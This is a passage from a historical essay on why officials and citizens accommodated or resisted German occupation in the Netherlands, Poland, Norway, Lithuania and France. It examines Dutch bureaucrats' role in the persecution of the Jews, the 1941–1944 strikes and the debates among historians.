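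His main case is the ministry of social affairs, where some officials did more than keep the state running. An average of 414,500 Dutch people were out of work in 1936, and the ministry's senior staff had watched one cabinet after another shelve their plans as too expensive. Now they could enact a plan by signing it. They introduced a decree on health insurance funds and, by September 1940, a centralised labour exchange. The acting secretary-general reportedly called the occupation a fine opportunity to improve social legislation without a minister or a parliament that might object. This resembles Vichy, although these officials wanted to end unemployment and had no interest in punishing the left.

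The new labour exchange soon helped supply Germany with workers:

- On 25 June 1940 the ministry told municipalities to treat jobs in Germany as suitable work, so that an unemployed man who refused one lost his benefit. The rule dated from 1938. A minister had secretly withdrawn it when war broke out, but the officials who knew this did not tell their secretary-general.
- In February 1941 Seyss-Inquart introduced compulsory labour within the Netherlands, starting with the unemployed and men who had left jobs in Germany without permission. Dutch staff ran the punishment camps.
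- In spring 1942 he extended compulsory labour to Germany. Some directors of regional labour offices protested, and the Catholic directors resigned together. The ministry then announced that a German official would sign the call-up forms whenever a director objected, and most of them withdrew their resignations.
- In April 1942 the Germans asked for 30,000 metalworkers.

Koopmans concludes that these officials were still trying to solve unemployment. They had thought about it for so long that they did not notice what the Germans were doing with their labour exchange until it was already under way.

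Yet the same ministry could obstruct when it wanted to. Its officials had long hoped to give every worker a compulsory employment record book, a German idea that one of them called a godsend. But when the Germans reacted too eagerly to the draft and suggested that an NSB member revise it, the ministry gave it to a reliable Dutchman, who stalled for several years by raising problems with every solution. Mayors resisted more openly. Late in 1942 many refused to let the Germans use the population registers to call up whole age groups for work, although the interior ministry eventually gave way. Dutch officials therefore knew how to delay, so habit alone does not explain their efficiency in other matters.

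### The measures against the Jews

The persecution of the Jews gave officials their most important reasons to delay or refuse. On 28 August 1940 the Germans orally told the interior ministry to stop appointing and promoting Jews. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies*, the secretaries-general discussed the order several times and protested, but agreed to carry it out in practice. The interior ministry sent a circular to the other ministries on 30 September.

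In October all public servants received a form, known as the Aryan declaration, on which to declare whether they were of Jewish descent. Nearly all filled it in. The Supreme Court's judges voted twelve to five to do so, although their president, Lodewijk Visser, was Jewish. A teacher with no Jewish relatives had only to make a true statement about his own family. In November the authorities used the answers to remove about 2,500 Jewish officials and teachers from their posts.

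The interior secretary-general later testified that his colleagues had decided this measure made some sense from a German point of view, if one accepted the German premise that the Jews were enemies. He said they found this deeply sad, but took responsibility for the measure because business had to continue. On 26 November, the law professor Rudolph Cleveringa protested at Leiden against the removal of a Jewish colleague, and students there and at Delft went on strike. The Germans arrested Cleveringa and closed both institutions.

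In January 1941 Seyss-Inquart ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Municipal clerks did the work. The German rules classed about 140,000 people as Jews. Koopmans attributes the speed and accuracy of the registration to a misplaced sense of duty and bureaucratic perfectionism.

Perfectionism was even more evident in the identity card. Jacob Lentz, head of the inspectorate of population registers, had designed one before the war. The cabinet turned it down in March 1940 because it thought a compulsory card treated every citizen as a potential criminal. The Germans wanted it, and from spring 1941 municipalities issued it to everyone over fifteen. It had a photograph and a fingerprint, was extremely hard to forge, and could be checked against a duplicate record in The Hague. Clerks stamped a J on the cards of Jews. Lentz did not belong to the NSB and seems to have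 cared mainly about the quality of the card.

The deportations began in July 1942. At first the Germans sent Jews call-up notices, and when too few reported, Dutch policemen fetched them from their homes in the evening. Moore (2013) notes in *London* that about 75 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands did not survive.

Each of these steps made the next one easier to carry out. The forms identified the people to dismiss, the registration provided the names and addresses for the round-ups, and the stamped card let a policeman recognise a Jew on a train. The steps also made refusal harder to justify. A clerk who had registered his Jewish neighbours in January would have had to explain why he objected to stamping their cards, which looked like a smaller act. As Waxman notes in her review, Philip Morgan finds a similar progression across western Europe, from apparently sensible economic and bureaucratic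 compromises to deportation.

Officials who hesitated were often told that the decision was not theirs. In January 1942 the national labour office passed on a German order to put a large group of unemployed Jews on separate work projects. One regional director replied that they belonged in the ordinary relief work. His superior answered that he had received an instruction and only had to carry it out, not judge it. Dutch officials also tried to avoid responsibility themselves by leaving formal decisions to the Germans, which they then carried out. The public saw orders signed alternately by Dutch and German officials, and Koopmans thinks this made the occupier look less like an enemy and weakened people's will to resist.

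### Gerhard Hirschfeld's account

The German historian Gerhard Hirschfeld, in *Zur Kollaboration der Niederländer mit der deutschen Besatzungsmacht 1940-1945*, sees two stages in this process. In the summer of 1940, most people thought the German victory had to have political consequences, and were ready for a working arrangement with the victors for the sake of peace and order. He calls this political accommodation, and finds in it the beginnings of both collaboration and conservative resistance.

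In the second stage, officials came to act on motives that arose from their institutions. The secretaries-general wanted to prevent "chaos" whatever the consequences, so they came to regard the organised resistance as a threat to order. They judged measures by their legal form and lost sight of their effects on people. Some of their decisions went well beyond what the emergency required and exceeded their powers. Few of the police shared Nazi beliefs. In his view, they helped to hunt wanted people, resisters and Jews mainly because their profession had taught them discipline and obedience, though some were also looking after their careers.

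Dutch businessmen kept their factories working for much the same reasons as Galopin's committee in Belgium, and they also feared that Germany would remove the machines from any plant that closed. Dutch industry therefore did about a third of its work for German customers, and more than half from 1944. Profits also encouraged cooperation, often reaching 100 to 200 percent in the building trade.

Houwink ten Cate points out in *De grenzen van de collaboratie* that Hirschfeld uses "collaboration" as broadly as Werner Rings does, so that it covers almost everyone. The Dutch historian J. C. H. Blom prefers "accommodation" for cooperation that did not come from political conviction, a desire for power or greed. That term suits the clerk at the registry, but it is less suitable for the officials who used the occupation to carry out their own labour policy. Those officials engaged in state collaboration,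 as Stanley Hoffmann defines it.

The timing supports the idea that institutions had a momentum of their own. Hirschfeld reports that many officials and businessmen admitted after the war that the events of summer 1940 had strongly influenced them, which fits the view that leaders accommodated because Germany seemed to have won. But he also finds that the German victories had less influence once the invasion of England had failed. Registration, the identity card and the round-ups all came later. If officials had cooperated only because they expected Germany to win, they should have become less helpful as that expectation faded. Fear could also explain why they kept cooperating, since refusing was more dangerous in 1942 than in 1940, but it explains the conduct of a policeman better than that of Lentz, who had designed his card before the Germans came.

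### The Nederlandse Unie

The Nederlandse Unie, or Netherlands Union, founded in July 1940, was the main expression of political accommodation in Hirschfeld's sense. Its leaders were Jan de Quay, a professor who later became prime minister, Louis Einthoven, the Rotterdam police chief, and Johannes Linthorst Homan, the queen's commissioner in the province of Groningen. They accepted that power had changed hands and wanted to replace the old parties with national unity, a stronger state and an economy organised by occupational group. They were fiercely anticommunist. Seyss-Inquart let them proceed because he hoped that the Dutch would gradually turn themselves into Nazis.

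Within weeks the Unie was the largest mass movement in the country's history. Hirschfeld puts its membership at about 800,000 in a population of just under nine million, while other estimates go as low as half a million. The least flattering interpretation is that hundreds of thousands of Dutch people were ready for an authoritarian state on good terms with Germany. The leaders' programme supports this interpretation. Hirschfeld traces the programme to years of conservative frustration with parliamentary democracy and with the division of Dutch society into religious and political blocs.

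But many members seem to have joined the Unie because it was a safe and legal way to show that they were Dutch and loathed the NSB. Hirschfeld suggests that hatred of the Dutch Nazis partly replaced a fight against the Germans that was no longer possible. He also describes the mood of this period as attentism, or waiting to see, but that fits the Unie poorly, since many members wanted to do something by joining.

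The membership figure doesn't show why people joined, because it includes both conservative reformers and patriots who only wanted to annoy the NSB. The Unie's later history suggests that national feeling limited how far it would accommodate the Germans. In the summer of 1941 its leaders refused to support the German war against the Soviet Union, and in December the Germans dissolved it.

### The strikes of 1941, 1943 and 1944

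The general pattern of compliance broke down on a large scale three times. On 22 and 23 February 1941, after weeks of street fights with NSB men in the Jewish quarter of Amsterdam, German police publicly seized more than 400 young Jewish men there. The banned Communist Party called a strike for 25 February. The trams stayed in their depots that day, and about 300,000 people in Amsterdam and nearby towns joined the strike. The party's role is hard to reconcile with Hirschfeld's statement that the Dutch communists gave up all resistance until Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June.

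The Germans broke the strike on the second day and killed nine people. They then fined Amsterdam 15 million guilders and replaced its mayor. In March they executed three strikers together with fifteen members of a resistance group. Almost none of the men seized in February survived the camps.

In The Hague, three secretaries-general appealed to the public not to commit sabotage. One of them later told the parliamentary commission that he thought the appeal came after the strike but before the Germans had taken impermissible measures such as shooting hostages. Koopmans argues that the strikers had surely stopped work because they did find German measures impermissible. He suspects that the senior officials had little idea what ordinary people thought.

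The second break came on 29 April 1943, when the German military commander announced that about 300,000 former Dutch soldiers, released in 1940, would have to return to captivity and work in Germany. Workers at a machine factory in Hengelo walked out that afternoon, and the strike spread through much of the country. Farmers refused to deliver milk. Estimates of the number of strikers run to half a million. The Germans imposed summary justice, executed about 80 people and shot nearly a hundred others. Most of the strikers were back at work within a week.

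On 17 September 1944, as Allied airborne troops landed near Arnhem, the government in London ordered a railway strike by radio. About 30,000 railwaymen stopped work, and many of them went into hiding until the liberation in May 1945. The government had guaranteed their wages, which the resistance paid with secretly raised loans. The Germans brought in their own railway staff and blocked food shipments to the western cities for about six weeks. This contributed to the famine of the following winter, in which about 20,000 people died.

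The railways best show what made these moments different, because the same men had acted otherwise before. From July 1942 they drove trains full of Jews to the transit camp at Westerbork and on to the German border. They never went on strike over this, and the last of these trains left Westerbork four days before the railway strike began. The Dutch government in exile in London had never asked them to refuse the deportation trains, but in September 1944 it ordered them to strike. By then the Allied armies were already in the country, and the men's families would have an income during the strike.

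The strikers of 1941 and 1943 had no such order and no prospect of early liberation. They reacted to sudden acts for which the Germans were plainly responsible. The first took place in the streets of Amsterdam, and the second threatened hundreds of thousands of households. The deportations were much worse than either, but people were taken one address at a time, with temporary exemptions for many, after two years of forms and registers. By then people in Amsterdam also knew how the Germans dealt with strikers.

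None of the three strikes began in a ministry. Koopmans observes that mayors, who lived closer to the population, gave the Germans more trouble than the officials in The Hague. In November 1940 leaders of the six large political parties had written to the secretaries-general, urging them to be vigilant and more restrained in working with the Germans. The secretaries-general did not welcome the letter, and the two groups had no further contact for years.

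### What people knew about the deportations

Officials can't fairly be blamed for failing the 1937 test if they did not know how much harm they were helping to do. In a 2012 book based on 164 wartime diaries by Jews and non-Jews, the historian Bart van der Boom made the fullest case that the Dutch did not know. He accepts that people heard terrible things. Queen Wilhelmina spoke on the radio of "systematic extermination", and OUPblog reports that 67 of the diaries used similar terms.

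His argument is about what those words meant to people at the time. In his 2017 article *The Auschwitz reservation*, he argues that the Dutch may have understood that the Germans wanted to destroy the Jews, but not how they were doing it. They imagined that hard labour, cold and hunger would kill people slowly, and they expected the war to end first. He told a conference, as reported by the Duitsland Instituut, that most did not believe the Germans killed deported Jews on arrival. Some of his students began the research convinced that everyone had known, and thought he was excusing terrible deeds. He told Bongers (2012), in *Crumbling guilt*, that most of them changed their minds after reading the diaries.

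This would have affected the decision whether to hide. Suppose a Jewish couple think they have a 50 percent chance of being caught in hiding, and that capture means death in a punishment camp. If they expect deportation to kill 30 percent of deportees before the war ends, reporting for the train looks safer. If they knew it would kill nearly everyone, they would hide. The figures are invented, but they show how people could greatly fear deportation and still underestimate its danger.

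The historians Evelien Gans and Remco Ensel have attacked van der Boom's method and conclusion. They accuse him of treating Jews and non-Jews as if they had been in the same situation, of playing down antisemitism and the difficulty of hiding, and of defining knowledge too narrowly. The first criticism is strong. Van der Boom argues that because many Jews obeyed although their own lives were at stake, non-Jews who obeyed need not have been indifferent. But a Jewish family without money or a safe address might report for deportation because it had no alternative, whatever it knew, and a registry clerk was not in that position.

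Burzlaff (2022), in *Silence and Small Gestures*, uses 500 Jewish testimonies to study how non-Jews behaved rather than what people knew. He finds many small acts of support and obstruction that neither "resistance" nor "collaboration" describes well. Most of the testimonies are interviews recorded decades later, so they are better evidence of how neighbours acted than of what anyone believed in 1942.

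Even if van der Boom is right about the gas chambers, ignorance of them only partly excuses officials. In November 1940 they could already see colleagues losing their posts because they had Jewish grandparents. By van der Boom's own account, diarists expected many of the deported to die eventually, which surely counted as harm to the population.

The interior secretary-general, Karel Frederiks, had also received a plain warning. Early in 1942 he asked Hanns Albin Rauter, the head of the SS and police in the Netherlands, what the Germans intended to do with the Jews they were moving to Amsterdam from other towns. According to Frederiks's draft letter to Seyss-Inquart, published by EHRI, a European network for Holocaust research, the answer was that the Germans would no longer discuss the Jewish question with Dutch authorities and that he was to stop interfering, because they did not consider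 Jews to be Dutch. Frederiks stayed in office and obtained exemptions for several hundred mostly prominent Jews, most of whom survived the war. But he could hardly still claim to be serving the interests of the whole population, because the exemptions did not cover most Jews.

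## The view that the occupier's plans decided who could accommodate: Poland, Norway and the Baltic

Karel Frederiks could put his question to the head of the SS in the Netherlands because Germany needed the ministry he ran. After 1939 no Pole held a comparable post. The fifth explanation of accommodation starts from that difference and holds that German plans for a country decided how far its leaders could accommodate the occupier, since a government cannot collaborate with a power that does not want it to exist. The Polish historian Piotr Majewski, interviewed by Sutowski in *Majewski*, calls the imbalance of power the defining feature of collaboration, because the occupier always sets the terms. *Osoblyvosti kolaboratsii v Ukraini ta Zakhidnii Yevropi* (Semenenko and Petrovskyi, 2019) reviewed research in English and German and found that most analysts take a similar view.

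### German plans for Poland

Hitler at first wanted Poland as a junior partner. In the months before the war he proposed an arrangement against the Soviet Union in exchange for Danzig and a road across Polish territory, and Poland refused. Majewski thinks this refusal partly explains the fury with which Germany later treated the Poles. If so, German policy in Poland did not follow from racial doctrine alone.

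After the conquest Germany annexed the west of Poland and put the centre, which it called the General Government, under the Nazi lawyer Hans Frank. The Soviet Union took the east. German police, and militias from Poland's German minority, began killing teachers, priests, landowners and officials. According to The New York Review of Books, they murdered tens of thousands of educated Poles in late 1939 and thousands more in early 1940. In November 1939 the SS summoned the professors of Kraków's university to a lecture and sent more than 180 people from there to concentration camps. Deák argues that German forces in western Europe reacted mainly to provocation, except in their murderous treatment of the Jews, but that in the east they needed no provocation.

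In a secret memorandum to Hitler in May 1940, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, proposed dividing the population in the East into as many splinters as possible, and listed Ukrainians, Belorussians and several much smaller groups that Germany should encourage (Himmler, 1940, *Himmler on the Treatment of Ethnic Groups and Jews in the East*). The Poles were to become a "leaderless labouring class" (*Himmler writes crucial memo*), but even a servile Polish government would have given them leaders.

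Frank sometimes sounded milder. In March 1940 he said that Hitler had told him to regard the General Government as the home of the Polish people. His lawyer read the passage out at Nuremberg, according to the transcript published by Harvard Law School. But in April 1940 Hitler banned any negotiation about Polish autonomy. SS planners later drafted the Generalplan Ost, a scheme for the whole of eastern Europe. Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial, says it provided for expelling some 31 million people, mostly Slavs, to western Siberia and bringing in 10 million Germans.

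The Germans also closed the Polish press and confiscated radio sets, which they did not do in most occupied countries. The New York Review of Books reports that the Polish-language papers they printed themselves were meant to spread despair and told readers that Slavs were an inferior race. This suggests that the Germans were not looking for Polish partners.

The calculation used for the French cabinet shows why such a policy left Polish leaders little reason to accommodate. If the occupier means to kill the educated and enslave the rest whether or not they resist, then C, the extra loss from having resisted if Germany wins, is close to zero. If G is 4 and C is 0.4, again invented numbers, the threshold is about 0.91, so even a politician who gave Germany a 90 percent chance of winning would have had reason to resist. The example fits the choice of a national policy better than an individual's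 decision, because individuals still had a great deal to lose when the Germans shot resisters and often their neighbours too.

### The Poles who offered to collaborate

A few Poles did propose terms to the Germans. The best known was Władysław Studnicki, a pro-German and antisemitic writer. Before the war he correctly predicted that Britain and France would not save Poland, that Germany would occupy it brutally, and that Germany would later attack the Soviet Union. He concluded that Germany would need Polish divisions and calm behind the front, and he tried to persuade German officials that killing Poles only made the Polish government in London more popular. Majewski thinks Studnicki wrongly expected Germany to behave like the great powers of 1914, which were brutal but did not exterminate a country's elite when that was against their own interests.

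Other Polish offers to collaborate also failed. Andrzej Świetlicki, who founded a pro-German party after the invasion, sent the occupiers several offers, but they arrested him and executed him in 1940. In July 1940, a group of Polish exiles in western Europe offered the German Foreign Office cooperation against the Soviet Union. The ministry made no use of the offer, according to Friedrich's *Collaboration in a "Land without a Quisling"*.

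In the first months, the Germans themselves sounded out the former prime minister and peasant party leader Wincenty Witos, the aristocrat Janusz Radziwiłł and the Kraków scholar Stanisław Estreicher, but all three refused. The historian John Connelly has pointed out that Polish refusals disappointed the Nazis. This weakens the claim that Poles merely lacked an opportunity to collaborate, though the opportunity was a poor one. The SS seized Estreicher and other professors in November 1939, and he died in a concentration camp before the end of the year.

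After the defeat at Stalingrad, some German officials wanted to try again to win the Poles over. In June 1943 Frank sent Hitler a secret report on how to do this, which Harvard Law School lists among the Nuremberg documents. In October 1944 an SS security office official who was drafting a new Polish policy noted that the Poles feared being destroyed like the Jews, according to a text in Holocaust Controversies' *RSHA report of October 1944* (2020). That year the Germans tried to recruit 12,000 Poles to fight the Soviet army. They got 699, of whom 209 deserted or proved unfit. Many Poles feared the Soviet Union, but by then few believed German promises.

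### The underground state

The Polish government crossed into Romania in September 1939 and eventually settled in London. It never surrendered, and its representatives in Poland built what Poles call the underground state, with its own secret courts, schools and army. The Home Army, the largest resistance force, had about 400,000 members at its height.

The courts set limits on dealings with the occupier, which the Dutch government in exile largely failed to do. Friedrich cites one historian's estimate that they handled about 5,000 cases of collaboration and passed 3,500 death sentences, of which the underground carried out 2,500. Their standards could be extreme. According to Deák, they branded people as collaborators merely for attending concerts of German music.

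Poland's reputation for refusing to collaborate therefore came partly from Poles enforcing a rule against collaboration. The rule was easier to enforce because no Polish minister was ordering the opposite. Majewski observes that policemen and officials felt unsure of their position because their prewar superiors had not told them to cooperate. Friedrich adds that people were much readier to work with the Germans in 1939 and 1940 than after the German army's first setbacks, so Poles looked less united in the early years than later.

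### "A land without a Quisling"

Vidkun Quisling was the Norwegian fascist leader whose name became a word for a traitor in 1940. The Polish underground press was increasingly proud that Poland had produced nobody like him. In 1943 one Catholic underground paper suggested that Poles repeated slogans about this because they had an inferiority complex. After the war the communist propagandist Stefan Jędrychowski called the claim false and hypocritical, but the communist leader Bolesław Bierut still boasted in his New Year's address for 1946 that "We had no Quisling".

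The phrase is accurate about governments, but below that level Germany relied on Poles, as it relied on local people nearly everywhere. About 73 percent of the mayors in the General Government outside Galicia were Polish. The administration grew from 122,700 employees in early 1941 to 206,300 by the middle of 1943. Village heads and rural officials helped to collect the food quotas. Friedrich's *Cooperation and Collaboration in Poland 1939-1946* describes the rural administration as indispensable to the cooperatives that gathered the food, which employed more than 40,000 people.

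The "Blue" police, named after their uniforms, are harder to excuse. In October 1939 the Germans ordered Poland's prewar policemen to report for duty on pain of death. The force had 11,500 men in 1942 and about 16,000 in 1943, roughly as many as the German uniformed police in the territory. It answered directly to German commanders. Its men chased black marketeers, guarded ghetto walls and later fought partisans. They also hunted Jews in hiding, and many blackmailed the people they found. In Częstochowa they made up about a quarter of the thousand men who carried out a large operation against the Jews in 1942.

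Some policemen were also in touch with the Home Army, often to protect themselves in case Germany lost. Adam Hempel's study plays down the force's part in the persecution, but Friedrich objects that Hempel relied on accounts by former policemen and did not check them against Jewish testimony. This is a serious flaw, since the policemen had good reason to leave out their own involvement.

The Baudienst, a compulsory labour service for young men, had about 45,000 members at its peak in 1944. From April 1942, men who evaded service could face death. The Germans used some of the conscripts to seal off Jewish quarters and search emptied houses, and gave them vodka before and afterwards. Archbishop Adam Sapieha of Kraków complained to Frank about this in November 1942. These conscripts had much less choice than a mayor, but their work helped the killers whether or not they did it willingly.

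The Germans did offer some Poles a way to accommodate, but only if they gave up their Polish identity. People who claimed German ancestry could register as ethnic Germans and receive 30 to 50 percent more food. In the General Government, the number of registered ethnic Germans grew from about 70,000 in 1939 to 264,000 by the end of 1943. In the annexed territories, the authorities often forced people to register.

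The Germans also declared the highlanders of the Tatra foothills a separate people, the Goralenvolk, in line with Himmler's memorandum. In some places a quarter of the population accepted this status, and in a few villages more than 90 percent did, according to Majewski. Many accepted it to get better treatment, but hardly any were willing to risk their lives for Germany. According to a German report, the highlanders who volunteered when the SS asked them to fight had tuberculosis or venereal disease and were constantly drunk.

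Even in Poland, people accommodated where the occupation left them enough to live on. The villages had less reason to resist than Warsaw did. Peasants sold food on the black market at high prices, and Friedrich cites research that they were comparatively well off until 1942. More than 80,000 people, mostly rural workers, volunteered for jobs in Germany in February and March 1940. Majewski wonders whether a more sensible German policy could have kept the countryside from supporting the partisans.

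### The dispute over the persecution of the Jews

In 2000 the historian Jan Gross published *Neighbors*, about the town of Jedwabne, where Polish inhabitants murdered hundreds of Jews in July 1941, burning most of them alive in a barn. The book caused a national argument because it showed Poles as perpetrators in a history where they had mostly appeared as victims.

Friedrich reports estimates of the number of Polish collaborators that range from 7,000 to about a million, mostly because people count different things. Narrower estimates are more informative. Gunnar Paulsson puts the number of blackmailers and informers in Warsaw at 3,000 to 4,000, in a city of 1.3 million. Jan Grabowski suggested in 2013 that as many as 200,000 Jews died in the hunt for those in hiding, but other historians think this figure is far too high.

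The Yale historian Wandycz replied to Friedrich in a letter to the journal, asking why, if the term "collaboration" was so broad, Friedrich had left out Jewish collaborators such as the ghetto police. The point about breadth is fair, but the comparison is weaker because, as Deák stresses, the Germans had condemned all Jews to death, while other people usually had some room to decide.

Fear partly explains the failure to help Jews. The Germans threatened to execute anyone who sheltered them. But Martin Winstone, a historian of the General Government, notes that Poles went on doing many other things that the Germans had threatened to punish with death. He suggests that rescuers also feared their own neighbours, and some still did after the liberation.

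Connelly thinks that few Poles collaborated by European standards, but he calls the widespread indifference to the Jews "structural collaboration". That term is too broad for explaining accommodation, since an indifferent bystander had made no arrangement with anyone. Connelly is right, though, that a country could refuse all political dealings with Germany and still contain many people who helped to kill Jews or profited from their deaths. The absence of a Quisling is therefore weak evidence of how a country's people treated Jews.

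### Norway, where an offer failed

Nazi doctrine counted both Norwegians and Danes among the Nordic peoples. Germany invaded the two countries on the same morning with much the same demands, and their kings were brothers. Yet only Denmark kept its government under German supervision, so racial rank alone does not explain how Germany treated them.

Luck accounts for some of the difference. At dawn on 9 April 1940 an old coastal fortress sank the cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying troops to seize Oslo. This gave King Haakon VII, the cabinet and parliament a few hours to escape by train. The cabinet had rejected the first German demands, but parliament, meeting inland that evening, was still willing to negotiate. Then Quisling announced on the radio that he had formed a government. His party, Nasjonal Samling, had won about 2 percent of the vote in the 1933 and 1936 elections and no seats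 in parliament.

The next day the German envoy demanded that the king appoint Quisling. Haakon told his ministers that he could not name a prime minister who had the confidence of neither the people nor parliament, and that he would abdicate if they thought they had to accept the demand. They supported him. German aircraft soon bombed the village where they were staying.

The fighting in Norway lasted two months. Unlike Denmark, Norway was long and mountainous and had help from British, French and Polish troops. The Allies left as France was collapsing, the king and cabinet sailed for Britain on 7 June, and the remaining Norwegian forces capitulated three days later. Majewski says in Sutowski's interview that Germany had wanted something like the Danish system in Norway but failed to get it because Quisling had misled the Germans about public opinion. They dropped him after six days, but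 by then they had lost the chance to bargain with the king.

Norwegian politicians came much closer to state collaboration that summer than the story of the king's refusal suggests. Hitler had sent Josef Terboven, a regional Nazi leader, to govern Norway as Reich Commissioner. Terboven offered to let a Norwegian council rule if parliament removed the king and the exiled cabinet. On 27 June, days after the French armistice, parliament's presiding officers asked Haakon to abdicate. He refused, but the talks continued, and in September members of parliament voted 92 to 53 to suspend him.

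Terboven then demanded more places on the council for Quisling's party, and the talks broke down. On 25 September he declared the monarchy finished, banned all other parties and appointed ministers mostly from Nasjonal Samling. A majority of Norway's elected representatives had been willing to give up their king for a native government, but the Germans demanded more than the representatives could accept. This supports the view that the occupier's terms were decisive.

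With Quisling's party in office, professional groups could no longer hope to keep politics out of their work. The Supreme Court judges resigned together in December 1940. In February 1942 Quisling, whom Terboven had just made head of a Norwegian government, created a compulsory teachers' corporation to help raise children in the party's spirit. Teachers across the country sent in the same short statement refusing to take part. Estimates of how many signed range from 8,000 to 12,000, out of 12,000 to 14,000 teachers.

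The government closed the schools for a month, supposedly to save fuel, and parents sent many protest letters. In March the police arrested about 1,100 male teachers. The Germans sent more than 600 of them to do hard labour at Kirkenes, in the far north. Most of the other teachers still refused to join the corporation. The schools reopened without a working corporation, and by November the prisoners had come home.

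The teachers won partly because most Norwegians despised the party making the demand, and because thousands of teachers gave the same answer at the same time. German restraint also helped. Kirkenes was harsh, but the Germans did not set out to kill Norway's educated class, as they had Poland's. Racial doctrine probably explains much of that difference. It may also have made accommodation harder in Norway, since Nazi leaders who saw Norwegians as kin wanted to convert them as well as govern them. Racial doctrine cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany ranked the Danes just as highly and mostly left them alone for three years.

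### Lithuania after a year of Soviet rule

The Germans were Lithuania's second occupier. The Soviet Union had annexed the country in the summer of 1940, and in mid-June 1941, a week before the German attack, Soviet police deported nearly 20,000 people. Many Lithuanians welcomed the German troops as liberators. Deák points out that most studies of collaboration in the region make little sense unless they consider both occupations together.

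The Lithuanian Activist Front, a nationalist group that Lithuania's former envoy had founded in Berlin, organised an uprising as the Soviet army withdrew. It formed a provisional government in Kaunas before the Germans could set up their own administration, and hoped Germany would recognise at least Lithuanian autonomy. The Front's leaders had offered a friendly state, but Germany wanted only their help, so it ended the government after six weeks and banned the Front in September.

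Lithuanian partisans murdered Jews in the first days, often without waiting for the Germans. Their pretext was that Jews had served the Soviet regime, though Soviet police had deported Jews as well. On 1 August the provisional government restricted the rights of Jews and ordered them to wear badges. By December, German units and their Lithuanian helpers had killed most of the country's Jews. Anger at Soviet rule helps explain the welcome for the German army, but the Front had called for removing the Jews from Lithuania before the invasion.

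In Lithuania, Germany got much of the benefit of collaboration without granting autonomy. In early 1944 about 900 German officials worked in the civil administration alongside some 20,000 Lithuanians. Germany had less success with military volunteers. An attempt to raise a Lithuanian Waffen-SS unit failed in 1943. In February 1944 the Germans tried again, with a force that would serve under a Lithuanian general and fight only inside Lithuania. About 20,000 men volunteered, and even the Lithuanian underground supported the force. When it refused to defend Germany, the Germans disbanded it brutally, and many of its members fled to the forests.

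The two recruiting drives suggest that the terms mattered, since the same population refused one and accepted the other within a year. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet army was also much closer in 1944, and many Lithuanians feared its return more than they disliked the Germans.

### Racial rank and what Germany needed

German plans for Lithuanians were almost as bad as those for Poles. According to Military Wiki, the Generalplan Ost called for removing 85 percent of Lithuanians, 80 to 85 percent of Poles and half of all Latvians. Yet Lithuanians, unlike Poles, had a native administration above the town level. Slovaks and Croats, whom the Nazis classed as Slavs along with Poles, received states of their own. Hitler loathed the Czechs, but they kept a president and a government under German supervision.

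Majewski explains these inconsistencies largely by geography. Germany wanted Ukraine for settlers but not Croatia, so the Croatian nationalists got a state, while their Ukrainian friends were sent to concentration camps after declaring one in 1941. Many of the concessions were also temporary. German officials in Prague were already discussing how to get rid of the Czechs after the war. Racial doctrine thus shaped Germany's long-term plans, but wartime needs often delayed them. Poland was the main exception. Majewski notes that holding Poland took far more men than holding France or the Czech lands, yet Germany still would not offer the Poles terms that might have freed troops.

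A credible offer therefore seems to have been necessary for state collaboration. Studnicki had no government to lead because Germany did not want one, and the Lithuanian ministers lasted only until the Germans had set up their own administration. Haakon's refusal shows that such an offer was not sufficient, although the demand that he appoint Quisling made that offer unusually bad. Worthless promises are also easier to recognise now than they were at the time. The 92 Norwegian politicians who voted to suspend their king thought they would get a government in return, but the man they were dealing with banned their parties two weeks later.

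Germany could obtain ordinary accommodation, such as a mayor's signature or a farmer's grain, with a threat or a small reward, without promising anyone a state. In the Polish countryside this worked fairly well until the quotas rose and the punishments for missing them became indiscriminate.

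## What turned accommodation into resistance between 1941 and 1944

As in Poland, more French people resisted as the Germans took more from them. But in France, German demands rose in the same years that Germany began to lose the war and underground organisations learned to hide, feed and arm people. Any of these could explain the growth in resistance. France is the best place to try to separate their effects, because the records are good and some of the turning points came months apart.

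Estimates of how many people resisted depend heavily on how resistance is defined, though the change over time is easier to establish. In a lecture at Yale, the historian Merriman (2008) compared two estimates for France. Robert Paxton put the share who resisted at 2 percent, while John Sweets, who studied the town of Clermont-Ferrand, arrived at 16 or 18 percent. Sweets's figure includes people who refused to step off the pavement for a German officer or who whistled during German newsreels.

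| Date | Turning point | Resistance in France |
|---|---|---|
| June 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union | Communists begin killing German soldiers and officials in August |
| September to December 1941 | The Germans shoot 245 hostages | Serious attacks stop for about four weeks after the October shootings, then resume |
| November 1942 | The Allies land in North Africa, and Germany occupies southern France | A few small bands form in the countryside, and most soon break up |
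| February 1943 | The German army surrenders at Stalingrad, and Vichy drafts young men for work in Germany | Thousands flee to the hills, but 165,000 people leave for Germany in six weeks |
| Summer 1943 | The Allies invade Sicily | Armed bands have about 25,000 members, and departures for Germany collapse |
| June 1944 | The Allies land in Normandy | Armed bands have about 100,000 members |

Opinion changed before conduct did. Vichy tracked it through regular reports from its prefects and a service that steamed open and read 320,000 to 370,000 private letters a week (Grémy 2009, *Les sondages d'opinion clandestins dans la France occupée*). The historian Pierre Laborie, who used both kinds of record, found that much of the public had turned away from Vichy's policies as early as 1941, although Pétain himself stayed popular for longer. On 12 August 1941 Pétain complained on the radio of an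 "ill wind" rising in several regions. Nobody had yet assassinated a German soldier in Paris then, and the labour draft was more than a year away. Most people who disliked the occupation in 1941 still complied with it, so a change of opinion alone cannot explain why some of them later resisted.

### The communists' armed campaign

From the summer of 1940, while the pact between Germany and the Soviet Union still held, the French Communist Party's illegal press attacked the recruitment of French workers for Germany, and the party organised protests when some of their trains left (Spina 2019, *La Résistance face au Service du Travail Obligatoire*). In May and June 1941 communists also helped to lead a strike of about 100,000 miners in the north. But the party began to kill Germans only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

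Sven Olaf Berggötz, the editor of Jünger (2011), *Zur Geiselfrage*, calls the German invasion of the Soviet Union the signal for communist resistance in France. On 13 August 1941 young communists clashed with French and German police in Paris, and the Germans executed two of those they had arrested. On 21 August two communists killed a German naval official named Moser. The book contains a secret memorandum about what followed, compiled by Ernst Jünger, a well-known writer who was serving as a captain on the staff of the German military commander.

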